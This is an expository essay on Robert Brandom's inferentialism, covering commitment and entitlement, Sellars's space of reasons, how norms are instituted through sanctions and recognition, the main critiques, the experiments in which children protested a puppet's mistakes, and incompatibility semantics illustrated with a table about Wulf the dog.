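# How people attribute commitments and reasons to one another: the inferentialist account, and its application to artificial agents

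## Background: reasons as part of a social practice

Inferentialism is the theory that a sentence means what it does because of its place in reasoning: what follows from it, what would justify it and what it rules out. The American philosopher Robert Brandom, who has developed the theory at greatest length, adds that to have a belief or a reason is to have a standing among others who can call one to account, much as owing money is a standing and not a feeling. On this view, people find out what someone believes by keeping track of what they may hold her to.

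### An ordinary exchange

Ana tells her neighbour Ben, "The bridge is closed." Ben asks how she knows, and she says she walked past this morning and saw a barrier across the road. That afternoon he meets her in her car, about to drive over the bridge to the shops, and says, "You said it was closed."

Ben's complaint makes sense only if Ana's remark did more than pass on information. She also took on a commitment, which means she became answerable for the claim that the bridge is closed. She stays answerable even if she forgets the remark or doesn't want to admit to it. When Ben asked how she knew, he was asking about her entitlement, meaning her justification for holding that commitment. The barrier gives her that entitlement. If she had invented the closure to keep Ben at home, she would have been just as committed but not entitled.

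Commitments and entitlements are normative statuses: they concern what a person ought to do or may do. People also take attitudes towards these statuses. Ben attributes a commitment to Ana when he treats her as having it, as he does when he reproaches her. Ana acknowledges the commitment when she accepts it as her own, in words or in conduct. To undertake a commitment is to do something that entitles others to attribute it, and the standard case is saying something like "The bridge is closed" in earnest. People usually acknowledge the commitments they undertake, but someone who signs a contract without reading it has undertaken commitments that she does not yet acknowledge.

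Ben can also infer from what Ana said that he will not be able to drive across the bridge. This is a material inference, one that is good because of what its non-logical words mean, like the step from "A is west of B" to "B is east of A". "The bridge is closed" is also incompatible with "Traffic is crossing the bridge as usual", which means that commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. People can be committed to both, and often are, but Ana cannot be entitled to both at once. Her driving suggests that she now takes the bridge to be open, so she owes Ben either a retraction (perhaps the council reopened it at noon) or an explanation of the drive that fits what she said.

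Brandom introduces commitment and entitlement as counterparts of obligation and permission. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that this analogy cannot be right, and he also doubts that commitment is really a normative notion. The analogy has at least two problems. First, a person is usually understood to be permitted to do whatever she has no obligation to refrain from doing. By analogy, people would be entitled to every claim whose denial they are not committed to. But a visitor who has never been near the river is not committed to the bridge's being open, and he is certainly not entitled to say that it is closed. Second, obligation normally brings permission, since a person who must do something may do it, but if Ana had invented the closure, she would have been committed to it without being entitled to it. The two notions therefore need their own definitions, and those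 given above do not depend on the analogy. Laurier's doubt about commitment itself is harder to settle. A defender can reply that Ben's reproach would be out of place if Ana owed him nothing, but that leaves open why she is bound by what she owes him.

### Sellars and the space of reasons

Brandom took the idea that knowing is a standing from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who reached it by asking what gives a simple observation its authority. Suppose someone looks at a tie and says "This is green." She has not inferred this from anything, yet others are right to take her word for it. Many empiricists explained this by appealing to a self-justifying inner awareness that presupposes no other knowledge. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, Sellars called this explanation the Myth of the Given and tried to explain the report's authority in another way.

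Sellars set two conditions for a report that something is green to express knowledge. First, the report must be a reliable sign of green things in standard conditions, so that a hearer can infer from someone's making it that something green is there. Second, unlike a thermometer, the speaker must recognise the authority of her own report, which requires her to know that reports of this kind are reliable signs. So nobody can know even one fact by observation without knowing many other things too. Sellars concluded that when we call a state knowledge, we are placing it in the "logical space of reasons", the space "of justifying and being able to justify what one says", rather than describing it empirically.

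Ana knows that the bridge is closed. Light from the barrier reached her eyes, and she will say "closed" if someone asks. Sellars's account of knowledge needs facts of this kind, including her reliability, but he argues that even a full list of them would leave something out. When we say that she knows, we also judge that she can justify what she says.

If observing requires knowing that one's reports are reliable, and that knowledge rests on earlier observations, then those observations required the same knowledge, and so on, which threatens a regress. Sellars replied that the speaker must now be able to cite the earlier episodes as evidence, but need not have known at the time that things were as she reported. A child who says "green" in front of green things is picking up a habit, and years later she can remember those occasions and use them as evidence.

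The reply does stop the regress, but it implies that the child's early reports do not count as knowledge, however accurate they are. Brandom later loosened the second condition. In *Making It Explicit* he describes an expert who can tell Toltec from Aztec potsherds by sight but does not trust her eye and waits for laboratory evidence. Her colleagues, who have seen her record, may consider her reliable before she does, and may therefore count her hunches as knowledge. The hunches still have a justification, but her colleagues supply it. Letting others supply the justification is a large part of what makes Brandom's version of the space of reasons social.

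Sellars still thought that knowledge has a foundation in one sense, since other claims rest on observation reports. But those reports depend in turn on general knowledge about when to trust them. He thought knowledge as a whole is rational because anyone can question any claim, though not all claims at once. Ben may ask about the bridge and then about the barrier, but he has to take something for granted each time.

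### Which explains which, speech or belief

In "Meaning" (1957), the philosopher H. P. Grice explained what a speaker means in terms of what she intends. Roughly, Ana means that the bridge is closed if she intends Ben to believe it, and intends him to do so partly because he recognises this intention. Grice and his followers then hoped to explain the meaning of words and sentences in terms of what speakers regularly mean by them. This approach explains the content of speech by the content of thought. Ana's beliefs and intentions already have their content, and she uses speech to convey it.

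In *Articulating Reasons*, Brandom proposes to explain the content of a claim by the act of claiming, and the content of a belief by the role that believing it plays. A person who asserts something authorises others to use her claim as a premise, and takes on the responsibility of showing, under suitable challenge, that she is entitled to it. Brandom then models belief on the commitment a speaker undertakes by asserting something. On this account, Ana's belief that the bridge is closed is the commitment she would undertake by saying so, even if she never says it.

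Brandom agrees with Donald Davidson that neither language nor thought can be fully explained in terms of the other. Claiming and believing are "two sides of one coin": one can have beliefs one never voices and make claims one does not believe, but nobody could make sense of either activity without the other. Michael Dummett came closer to a full reversal of Grice when he described judgment as the interiorisation of the outward act of asserting, which makes thinking a kind of silent speech. Brandom reverses only Grice's starting point. He begins with the public act because that is what other people can challenge and rely on.

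Communication without a shared language is an awkward case for Brandom. A stranger who shares no language with a driver can stand in front of the bridge and wave her arms, and the driver will understand. Grice's account handles this easily, because she intends the driver to see that something is wrong and to recognize that intention. Brandom has to say either that she brings her concepts from a language she already speaks, or that her waving has no conceptual content. The first answer is plausible for an adult but less so for a child who cannot yet talk. Grice's difficulty is that his analysis begins with a belief *that the bridge is closed* and does not explain what gives the belief that content. A follower of Grice needs a further theory, perhaps one on which beliefs represent states of the world as maps do. Brandom hopes to cover belief and speech with one theory. He says that his introduction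 sets out these choices of strategy without arguing for them, so the case for them has to come from what the finished theory can explain.

### Two senses of "believes"

When Ben sees Ana's car, he might say, "She believes the bridge is open," or "She believes it's closed, and she told me so this morning." Both uses of "believes" are correct, but the first refers to what Ana is disposed to say and do, and the second to what she is committed to.

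A person can believe something in one of these senses but not the other without being inconsistent. Suppose Ana knows that the number 12 bus uses the bridge, and she says that the bridge is closed. She is then committed to the claim that the bus isn't running on its usual route, though the thought has never crossed her mind and she may well be standing at the bus stop. Ben can fairly tell her, "By your own account there's no bus." She believes it in the sense of commitment but not in the sense of disposition.

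Which sense matters depends on what one wants to know. Someone predicting where Ana will be at four o'clock should look at her dispositions, but someone deciding whether to rely on her word, or whether she has contradicted herself, needs her commitments. Brandom is mainly interested in commitments and often avoids the word "belief" to prevent confusion. Critics can object that the commitment sense counts far too many things as beliefs, since a mathematician who accepts some axioms would believe every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody will ever prove. That is absurd as a description of her state of mind, but about right as a statement of what she is answerable for, because a colleague who refutes one of the theorems has refuted her axioms too.

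### Sapience and sentience

If believing is a matter of commitments, then not everything that responds to its surroundings has beliefs. Brandom distinguishes sentience from sapience. Sentience is being awake and able to feel, as a cat is when it is hungry or in pain, while sapience is grasping concepts and giving reasons.

Brandom's usual illustration is a parrot that has learned to say "red" when it sees something red. *Centrality of Sellars Two Ply Account of Observation* compares it with a person who reports red things. Both have what Brandom calls a reliable differential responsive disposition, a steady tendency to respond differently to things of one kind than to everything else. Artefacts can have such dispositions too, and a scientist can describe them in purely physical terms. But only the person is sapient. When she says "That's red", she is committed to the thing being coloured,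 and she cannot also be entitled to say that it is green all over. For the parrot, nothing follows from "red" and nothing is incompatible with it. Brandom defines grasping a concept as the practical ability to tell what else applying it would commit one to, what would entitle one to apply it, and what would preclude that entitlement. The parrot could be right about colours more often than the person and still lack this ability.

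Brandom chooses to emphasize what separates concept users from other creatures over what they share, and he admits that such a theory may neglect the similarities. He treats how sharp the line is, and whether there are cases in between, as a further question. A two-year-old who says "red" correctly and can draw a few conclusions from it seems to be an in-between case. The approach also gives sensation only a small role. Sellars had kept sensations in his account as real inner episodes, though not as pieces of knowledge, while Brandom relies on the dispositions alone.

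### The main works

Sellars presented *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* as three lectures in London in March 1956 and published it that year. David Lewis's "Scorekeeping in a Language Game" (1979) compared a conversation to a baseball game because each has a score that changes with every move and determines which moves are correct next. Brandom's article "Asserting" (1983) treated asserting a claim as licensing others to draw inferences from it and accepting a duty to justify it. His *Making It Explicit* (1994) combined these ideas in a theory in which every participant keeps track of everyone's commitments and entitlements, including her own. *Articulating Reasons* (2000) is a shorter introduction to the same theory.

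Brandom's later books extend the theory. In *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), he asks what people must be able to do in order to use a given vocabulary, and one chapter applies that question to artificial intelligence. *A Spirit of Trust* (2019) is his reading of Hegel's *Phenomenology*, from which he draws an account of how people bind themselves and one another by norms over time. *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons* (2024), written with Ulf Hlobil, is a formal treatment of implication and incompatibility that allows for the way adding a premise can make a good inference bad in everyday reasoning.

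Brandom calls the model in *Making It Explicit* an artificial idealisation of actual practice. Real speakers forget what others have said, leave doubtful claims unchallenged out of politeness, and rarely work out what follows from their own remarks. None of this counts directly against the model, because Brandom is describing what people are answerable for, not what goes through their minds. Ben would have had the right to ask Ana how she knew even if he had never done so. To refute the model, a critic would need to find a practice of making claims in which nobody has that right, or in which having it makes no difference to how people treat one another.

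## How being treated as committed makes a person committed

Something must make it true that Ana owes Ben a retraction or an explanation. Brandom argues that people create commitments by treating one another as committed, mainly by being prepared to respond when someone fails to meet a commitment. In *Making It Explicit* he builds up to this idea through three practices much simpler than making claims.

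### A ticket, a shilling and a promise

A theatre ticket gives its holder an entitlement without a commitment. The doorkeeper attributes the entitlement by letting her in, and he withholds it from people without tickets by turning them away. Turning someone away is the sanction here, and one can describe it without any normative words: a man stands in a doorway and pushes people back onto the pavement. The ticket holder doesn't have to go to the play, and if she stays at home nobody can reproach her. (The doorkeeper does need some standing of his own, since a stranger who blocked the door would only be a nuisance, but the example sets this aside.)

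The second practice brings in commitment. In eighteenth-century England, a man could join the army by accepting a coin, the queen's shilling, from a recruiting officer. This let people enlist who could not sign their names, but recruiters abused it by pressing the coin on men too drunk to know they were enlisting. Taking the coin entitled the officers to attribute to such a man a commitment to serve, whatever he thought he was doing. They attribute this commitment by being ready to court-martial him if he fails to report for duty. Part of this sanction can be described physically, as soldiers locking a man up, but kidnappers also lock people up. Calling it a court-martial implies that the officers have the authority to try him for neglecting a duty, and "authority" and "duty" are normative words.

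A promise involves both commitment and entitlement. If Ana promises to drive Ben to the station on Friday, she undertakes a commitment and entitles Ben to rely on her, so he need not book a taxi. Ben attributes the commitment to her. If she doesn't turn up, he may shout at her, but he can also impose a sanction that belongs to the practice of promising, by refusing to accept her word the next time she says "I promise". He then treats her as no longer entitled to commit herself to him in this way. No physical description would capture this, because an onlooker would see only Ben ringing for a taxi, which he might do for many reasons.

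Brandom distinguishes the two kinds of sanction with another example. In an imaginary community, people must show a certain kind of leaf before they enter a hut. If the others beat anyone who goes in without one, an observer can describe the sanction in physical terms. If instead the offender loses the right to attend the weekly festival, the sanction is a change in what he is entitled to, and the observer must then find out what happens to people who attend the festival without the right. They might be beaten, or they might lose some further right. Brandom allows for communities in which every sanction is a change of normative status.

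### Why attributing comes first

The drunken recruit became a soldier even though he acknowledged no commitment in the tavern. In the simplest cases, then, attributing a commitment to someone is enough to commit them, and Brandom defines the other attitudes in terms of attributing. Fossen explains in *Politicizing Brandom's Pragmatism* that even acknowledging a commitment means attributing it to oneself.

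There is also an argument against starting from acknowledgement. Suppose Ana were bound only by the commitments she thought she had. She could decide while driving that "The bridge is closed" had never ruled out driving across it, and she would be right, because only her own view would count. She could then do whatever she liked and call it keeping her word. For her to be bound at all, someone else must be in a position to tell her that she has got her own commitment wrong.

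Hattiangadi (2003), in *Making it Implicit*, lays out Brandom's explanation in stages. Brandom explains a person's normative status by other people's attributions of it. He explains these attributions by practical attitudes, which are ways of treating people that do not require any thoughts about norms. He explains the attitudes, at least to begin with, by a disposition or willingness to impose sanctions.

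### Rules and regularities

Brandom has two arguments for explaining norms by how people treat one another, both taken from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. One is against the idea that every norm is an explicit rule, and the other is against the idea that norms are just regularities in behaviour.

People can misunderstand a rule. A learner who is told to apply "green" to green things might take the rule to cover green things examined before tomorrow and blue things examined after that. (The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for a predicate of this sort.) Her teacher could give her a second rule for interpreting the first, but she could misunderstand that too and need a third. If understanding a rule always took another rule, nobody would ever understand one. Brandom concludes that people must be able to go right or wrong in practice before they can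 state any rule, and that explicit rules depend on norms implicit in what people do.

An implicit norm must be more than a regularity in what people do, because any finite stretch of behaviour fits endlessly many patterns. Suppose a pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 11. He has broken the pattern "add two" but followed the pattern "add two as far as 8 and then add three". Whatever he wrote after 8 would fit some pattern, so if being correct only meant fitting a pattern, nothing would be a mistake. Brandom calls this problem gerrymandering, after the practice of redrawing electoral districts to suit a result, and it applies equally to a machine's output.

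Brandom argues that appealing to what the pupil is disposed to write doesn't help either. If the pupil is disposed to write 11, then 11 is correct by that standard, and again he cannot go wrong. Hattiangadi thinks Brandom dismisses theories based on dispositions too quickly, since their defenders have more to say about error than this, but she grants him the point to see what follows from it.

Brandom's own proposal adds a second person. The teacher crosses out the 11, and so treats it as a mistake even though it fits a pattern. But crossing out is behaviour too, and her past crossings-out fit as many patterns as the pupil's numbers do. As Trafford explains, Brandom denies that sanctioning can itself be a mere regularity or disposition, because the same problem would then arise for the sanctions. The account must therefore depend on whether the teacher was *right* to cross out the 11.

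### Explained or presupposed?

Because the account uses the word "right", a critic can ask whether Brandom has explained normativity or assumed it. Gideon Rosen raised a form of this objection in "Who Makes the Rules around Here?" (1997). As Hattiangadi summarises him, Rosen sees no sensible way in which taking something to be correct could come first and make it correct. Paper does become money because people take it to be money, but those people already have beliefs and intentions about it. Brandom cannot start from those, because the content of beliefs is what he hopes to explain. Laurier reports that Rosen, in a later reply, asked whether we understand normativity any better than meaning, and well enough to explain meaning in terms of it.

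Hattiangadi uses Brandom's two Wittgensteinian arguments against him. Brandom describes imaginary ancestors who have no language and who treat one another's acts as incorrect by beating each other with sticks. In a 1997 reply to critics, he confirmed that he thinks norms can exist before language. Hattiangadi imagines two such creatures, John and Emma. John points at something and makes the sounds "That's red", and Emma later punishes him. She might be holding him to a commitment to say "That's not blue" or "That's not grue". Emma has no thoughts that could settle which, since nobody has thoughts at this stage, and her dispositions to punish fit both. If Brandom adds that she punishes John because she grasps what "red" rules out, then she is following a rule, and one can ask how she understands that rule correctly.

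She considers three replies Brandom could give. The first is that the creatures detect normative statuses, as they detect colours. But then the statuses existed before anyone instituted them, and Brandom holds that we create norms ourselves. The second is that the norms come from us, when we interpret the creatures as holding each other to commitments. An anthropologist who visits a distant people may well have to proceed like this, but the story of Emma and John is about what has to be in place before anyone can interpret anything. If they need our explicit talk of norms in order to have norms, the explicit comes before the implicit, which reverses Brandom's order of explanation.

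The last possibility is that Brandom takes norms as basic and never meant to explain them. Hattiangadi agrees that most of *Making It Explicit* would survive on this reading. But she objects that Brandom says he will satisfy the conditions set by Wittgenstein's arguments, and that someone who declines to explain norms should at least give a reason for thinking those conditions illegitimate. She concludes that a better theory of dispositions is the most promising foundation for the rest of his system.

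Brandom's defenders disagree about what he should say. Kiesselbach, in *From Practical Attitude to Normative Status*, accepts that the attitudes have to be described in normative terms but denies that this makes the account viciously circular. He suggests that several people's attitudes can validate one another. Ana could have standing to correct Ben because he accepts her corrections, and he could have standing to correct her because she accepts his. This would explain how authority could begin without a prior source. I doubt that it helps with Emma and John, because two creatures could accept each other's corrections whether they were enforcing "blue" or "grue".

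In *Implicit Norms*, Salis (2019) answers Hattiangadi more directly, arguing that she misunderstands the role of sanctions. He adds an expressivist reading, on which normative vocabulary lets people say openly what they already do in practice. In *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, Lauer (2009) also finds a reading of the book that is neither reductive nor circular, but only by correcting Brandom's own description of the project. Marchettoni, in *Brandom’s Theory of the Institution of Norms*, remains unconvinced because he thinks all talk of normative attitudes can be translated into talk of dispositions without loss.

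The critics seem right that Brandom has not derived norms from anything non-normative. He acknowledges this when he refuses to eliminate normative vocabulary from his account. The examples of the ticket, the shilling and the promise still show how one person's status depends on what others are entitled to do to her, but not how entitlements arose in the first place. The story about sticks looks like an attempt to explain that, and it is the weakest part of the account.

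### Children who corrected a puppet

Psychologists have studied how early children treat other people's acts as mistakes. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, worked with four groups of 24 German-speaking children aged two or three. In the first study, an adult showed each child how to get a block into a gutter at the end of a board, either by pushing it with a bat or by tipping the board. In the experimental condition, she called the pushing "daxing" and marked the tipping as an accident. In the control condition, she presented both methods as equally good. A puppet called Max, worked by a second experimenter, then announced that he was going to dax or, in the control condition, that he was going to show the child something. In both conditions, he then tipped the board.

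The researchers counted normative protest, such as "No! It does not go like this!", separately from orders such as "Take the stick!", which might express only a preference. The three-year-olds made more normative protests when tipping was a mistake than when it was not (t(23) = 3.32; partial eta squared, a measure of effect size from 0 to 1, was 0.32). The two-year-olds showed no reliable difference on this measure (t(23) = 1.14, p = 0.26). When the researchers counted orders as well, whether tipping was a mistake made a difference across both ages (F(1, 46) = 11.98). Children who had readily helped Max in simpler warm-up tasks also protested more, so some who did not protest may have noticed the mistake but been too shy to mention it.

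In the second study all the children learned the game, and only Max's announcement varied. In one game, players could put a building block into a hole in a wall only after throwing another block like a die and getting blue. Max ignored this rule and built with the blocks. Three-year-olds protested when he had said he would dax too, and hardly ever when he had said he would rather build (t(23) = 4.73 for normative protest, effect size 0.49). Another group of two-year-olds played a simpler version. They made too few normative protests to analyse, but when orders were counted as well, they also objected more if Max had said he was joining in (t(23) = 2.63, effect size 0.23).

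This second result fits Brandom's notion of undertaking fairly well. Max did the same thing in both conditions, and it became a mistake because he had said he was playing, which entitled the children to hold him to the rules. A two-year-old who orders Max to take the stick may also be treating his act as wrong before she has the words to say so. But all these children could already talk, and they had learned the games with the help of a new verb, so the result cannot establish that creatures without language could have norms, which Hattiangadi denies.

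What the protests express is also uncertain. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) point out in *Young children's protest* that a child might object because Max disobeyed an adult, because he seemed unable to follow the rule, or because he said one thing and did another. The last explanation is a serious possibility for the second study, because Max's words matched his actions in the control condition but not in the experimental condition.

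Later experiments address parts of this. Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues (2009), in *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games*, varied the place instead. Objects had their ordinary use at one location and a special function in a game at another, so the same ordinary act was a mistake only at the second. Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) count this among the studies in which young children quickly drew conclusions about how anyone ought to play. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, removed the normative language and report that children still treated the actions as having a right way to be done. That makes disobedience to an adult a less likely explanation, because the adult had not told anyone how the action should be done. They add that a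 child might conform to a rule just to please adults or avoid their sanctions, but that these motives would not explain why she corrects somebody else. These follow-ups share authors with the original experiment and vary its design, so they are not independent replications.

*Developing an understanding of social norms and games* makes a different criticism, that the rules defining a game are not social norms at all and that experiments on them reveal little about how children come to understand social norms. The paper says normativity begins in the first year of life, in a practical skill that infants develop by taking part in activities with others. Brandom could welcome that, since his account needs people to follow norms in practice before they can state them as rules. But an infant's reactions, like Emma's, would fit more than one norm.

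### Commitment and obligation

Hattiangadi asks where norms come from, while Laurier asks whether commitment is a norm of any familiar kind. Besides the mismatch between entitlement and permission, he objects to Brandom's suggestion that being committed to do something could mean not being entitled not to do it. Suppose Ana has promised Ben that she will be at the station at four and promised her sister that she will be at the hospital at the same time. By this definition, the first promise takes away her entitlement to be at the hospital and the second takes away her entitlement to be at the station, so she is entitled to keep neither. Yet Brandom accepts that someone with incompatible commitments may still be entitled to carry out one of them, so Laurier rejects the definition.

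Laurier also doubts that a commitment always brings a reason with it. A man might be committed to killing his neighbour because he said he would, or because it is the only way to achieve one of his goals. This commitment does not seem to give him a reason to kill the neighbour, at least in the sense in which people have reasons for what they are entitled to do.

Brandom's account of sanctions suggests a reply. If nobody would be right to reproach the man for letting his neighbour live, then saying he would kill him never committed him to doing so. But others can fairly demand that he not keep his goal while refusing the only means to it, and he can meet that demand by giving up the goal. On this reply, a commitment makes a person liable to certain demands but need not give him a reason to do what he is committed to doing. The reply relies on the words "right" and "fairly", so only someone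 who already accepts Brandom's starting point can take it as support for the claim that commitment is normative.

Laurier notes that "entitlement" is also ambiguous. The barrier Ana saw may entitle her outright to say that the bridge is closed, or it may only count in favour of saying so, in which case a notice that the council had reopened the bridge could outweigh it. Brandom uses "entitlement" for both. He also relies throughout on the notion of a reason without making it one of his basic terms, and Laurier thinks the theory needs a clearer account of how the three notions are related.

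### Power, dispute and recognition

The queen's shilling is an uncomfortable example for a theory of how people become committed. The recruiter tricked the man, and the army can punish him. If social practice determines who is committed to what, it seems to follow that he really is committed to serve and has no grounds for complaint. According to Fossen, Robert Pippin reads Brandom in roughly this way, as a kind of positivist about norms who thinks existing practice settles what people are committed to.

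Fossen replies that on Brandom's model no participant's verdict is final, because each keeps score from her own position and the scores differ. The officers attribute a commitment to the recruit, while his sister may attribute none and regard the court-martial as an assault. Fossen therefore describes social practice as a continuing contest in which the standards are themselves open to dispute. He calls a practice farcical when people treat it merely as if it created genuine commitments, but those commitments are disingenuous or illegitimate on some interpretation of the practice within their wider practices. The sister could say this about recruitment by trickery and appeal to what the same people accept about contracts signed by drunks. A protest like hers has to make sense even about customs such as greetings, about which Brandom thinks a whole community cannot be wrong, as Reinikainen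 notes in *Brandom and the Pragmatist Quest for Semantic Objectivity*.

Fossen shows that the theory leaves room for criticism, but he gives the critic no advantage. The officer also keeps score, he can call the sister's view a misinterpretation, and he has soldiers to enforce his own view. We need some way of distinguishing authority from the power to punish before we can say that the sister is right and the officer wrong.

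In his later work, Brandom (2018) describes making a claim as exercising one's authority to make oneself responsible. Ana alone can decide whether to promise Ben a lift, but once she has promised, she can't decide what would count as keeping the promise, because then it wouldn't bind her to anything. Ben and others who hold her to the promise have that part of the authority. In *A Spirit of Trust* Brandom adds, following Hegel, that they have this authority only if she recognises them as having it, and that they are answerable for how they use it. His usual illustration is the wish to be a good chess player. I decide whose play I respect, but those players then decide whether I am any good. If I respect anyone who can move the pieces, I can easily get their approval, but it is worth little.

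Power alone does not give a person authority. In Hegel's story of the master and the servant, the master demands obedience but admits no responsibility to the servant. The servant's recognition of the master counts for nothing, because the master does not recognise the servant as entitled to judge. Brandom treats the master's position as a mistake about what authority is. A commander whom people obey only out of fear can punish them, but he cannot make them responsible to him.

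Mutual recognition does not answer Rosen or Hattiangadi, because recognising someone already means attributing authority to her. But it changes how we should understand the drunken recruit. He did not recognise the officer as having a claim on him, and probably did not recognise him at all. Brandom could say that the recruit had long accepted the army's authority and the custom of the shilling, as a member of the society that maintained them. If he had not, the later theory implies that he was a prisoner when he woke and owed the army nothing.

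## How claims get their content from what follows from them

When Ben holds Ana to "The bridge is closed", he needs to know what she is answerable for, such as that her claim conflicts with driving across but not with buying bread. Inferentialists think the content of the claim consists in such facts. Gottlob Frege had part of the idea in 1879, when he wrote that two sentences have the same "conceptual content" if the same conclusions follow from each, given the same further premises. "The Greeks defeated the Persians at Plataea" shares its conceptual content with "The Persians were defeated by the Greeks at Plataea". Brandom, in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, builds on this definition and regrets that Frege later made truth rather than inference the subject of logic.

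### Three relations between claims

Anyone committed to "Pittsburgh is west of Princeton" is also committed to "Princeton is east of Pittsburgh". Inferences like this preserve commitment. In *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality*, Brandom argues that no practice could count as making assertions without some such inferences, because if saying one thing never obliged anyone to accept another, we could learn nothing else about a person from what she had said. He can imagine someone holding an isolated belief, such as that cows look goofy, and drawing no conclusions from it, but he doesn't think all of anyone's beliefs could be like that.

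Someone who is about to strike a dry, well-made match is entitled to say that it will light. She isn't committed to saying so, and she can wait and see without contradicting herself. Her inference preserves entitlement but not commitment. Brandom regards commitment-preserving inferences as generalising deduction, and entitlement-preserving ones as generalising induction.

Claims can be incompatible, as "The swatch is green" and "The swatch is red" are. People therefore have to assess entitlement in two stages. They first ask which claims a speaker has some justification for, and then rule out those that are incompatible with her other commitments. The woman with the match is provisionally entitled to "It will light", but she loses that entitlement if she is also committed to "There is no oxygen in the room".

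Brandom holds that every commitment-preserving inference also preserves entitlement, though he leaves out the argument. The paradox of the preface, which David Makinson published in 1965, makes this doubtful. A guidebook writer may be entitled to each of the thousand statements in her book, and she is committed to the claim that they are all true, since it follows from them. But she knows that long guidebooks contain mistakes, so she hardly seems entitled to say that hers has none. Brandom can use the two-stage assessment to reply that she has a provisional entitlement to the conclusion but loses it because of what she knows about guidebooks.

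The inference about Pittsburgh is a material one. Schaefer (2016) explains that on Brandom's theory a material inference, such as the step from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido is a mammal", is good without a conditional premise. Many philosophers would say instead that the Pittsburgh inference has a hidden premise, "If one place is west of another, the second is east of the first", which makes it logically valid. Sellars called this view a "received dogma". Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 that requiring a premise to license every step leads to a regress like the one about rules for interpreting rules.

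Carroll's regress proves only that a reasoner needs some rules that are not premises, so a defender of hidden premises can say that the rules of logic are enough. Brandom asks in reply what we gain by crediting someone with an unspoken mastery of logic when all she displays is an ability to tell good inferences about places from bad ones. He also points out that we can define formal validity in terms of material goodness. An inference is good because of its form if it is materially good and stays good when we keep certain words fixed, such as "if" and "not", and replace the others in any way. He sees no way to define material goodness in terms of formal validity.

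### When a word applies and what follows from applying it

Michael Dummett distinguished the circumstances in which a word properly applies from the consequences of applying it. According to Brandom, anyone who uses a word endorses the inference from those circumstances to those consequences. Understanding the word requires some grasp of both. Someone who has a meter that detects "gleeb" things, but has no idea what follows from a thing's being gleeb, understands the word no better than a parrot that says "red" understands "red". A recruit who knows that soldiers who are "AWOL" may be arrested, but not what makes a soldier AWOL, has the opposite problem.

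Two claims can differ in content even if the circumstances in which someone may make them are the same. Brandom suggests that we could regulate the word "foresee" so that he may say "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel" exactly when he may say "I will write a book about Hegel". The two claims would still have different consequences. "If I will write the book, then I will write it" is perfectly safe, but "If I foresee that I will write it, then I will write it" is risky, since a bus might hit him before he writes it.

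The circumstances in which it is correct to apply a word like "red" include seeing something red, which is not a premise. Brandom's position therefore depends on a broad notion of inference. Peregrin (2014), in *Inferentialism*, describes it as the view that inferential rules are enough to give words meaning, provided that they include moves from situations to claims and from claims to actions. Under one such rule, it is correct to claim "This is a dog" when pointing at a dog. Including these moves makes the theory easier to defend but weaker than its name suggests, because the meaning of "dog" then depends partly on dogs and not only on other claims.

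Dummett's example of a word that contains a bad inference is "Boche", an old insult for Germans. The word applies to anyone who is German, and applying it implies that he is barbarous and more prone to cruelty than other Europeans. A person who rejects this inference can't say that there are no Boche, because that would amount to saying that there are no Germans. Nor can she say that the Boche are as kind as anyone else, because calling them Boche commits her to the opposite. She can only refuse to use the word. In a story Brandom tells, Oscar Wilde makes this kind of refusal when a prosecutor asks him whether a passage is blasphemous, answering that "blasphemy" is not one of his words.

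Dummett objected to "Boche" because it let people draw conclusions about Germans that they could not have drawn without it. Brandom disagrees, because useful new words do this too. When scientists introduced the concept of temperature, they connected ways of measuring it with consequences that nobody had linked to those measurements before. Brandom objects to "Boche" because nobody can be entitled to the inference it contains. He doesn't expect any general test for this, so people have to examine their words one at a time.

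"Boche" is also a problem for Brandom's claim that mastering concepts includes endorsing inferences like the one about east and west. The person who refuses to say "Boche" does so because she understands it. Brandom also defines grasping a concept as being able to tell what applying it would commit one to. That definition fits her much better, and it is the only one he needs, so he could drop the demand for endorsement.

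### Entailment from incompatibility

Brandom uses incompatibility to define a further kind of inference. A claim p entails a claim q when everything incompatible with q is also incompatible with p. Usually, p is incompatible with other claims too. "The swatch is vermilion" entails "The swatch is red" because whatever rules out its being red also rules out its being vermilion.

Here is a language with four sentences, all about an animal called Wulf.

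| Claim p | I(p), the claims incompatible with p |
|---|---|
| Wulf is a dog | Wulf is a cat; Wulf is a trout |
| Wulf is a mammal | Wulf is a trout |
| Wulf is a cat | Wulf is a dog; Wulf is a trout |
| Wulf is a trout | Wulf is a dog; Wulf is a mammal; Wulf is a cat |

In the table, the only claim incompatible with "Wulf is a mammal" is "Wulf is a trout", which is also incompatible with "Wulf is a dog". So "Wulf is a dog" entails "Wulf is a mammal". The converse fails, because "Wulf is a cat" is incompatible with his being a dog but not with his being a mammal. "Wulf is a cat" also entails "Wulf is a mammal", and "Wulf is a trout" entails only itself. We can infer that dogs are mammals from what each sentence excludes, even though nothing in the table states it.

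Suppose the language gains a fifth sentence, "Wulf is asleep", which is compatible with all the others. Its set of incompatible claims is empty, and the empty set is a subset of every set, so by the definition every sentence entails that Wulf is asleep. Adding "Wulf is awake" fixes this, because "Wulf is asleep" is then incompatible with something that "Wulf is a dog" is not. The definition therefore gives sensible results only in a rich enough language. English probably is one, but it is odd for an entailment between two claims to depend on what else people can say.

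In the full theory, incompatibility holds between sets of claims. "Ana has exactly one pet", "Wulf is Ana's pet" and "Tom the cat is Ana's pet" are compatible in pairs but not all together, assuming Wulf and Tom are different animals. Fermüller and Hafner (2022), in *Revisiting Brandom's Incompatibility Semantics*, therefore define entailment for sets of premises. The premises entail a conclusion when every set incompatible with the conclusion is also incompatible with the premises, or equivalently, when everything compatible with the premises is compatible with the conclusion.

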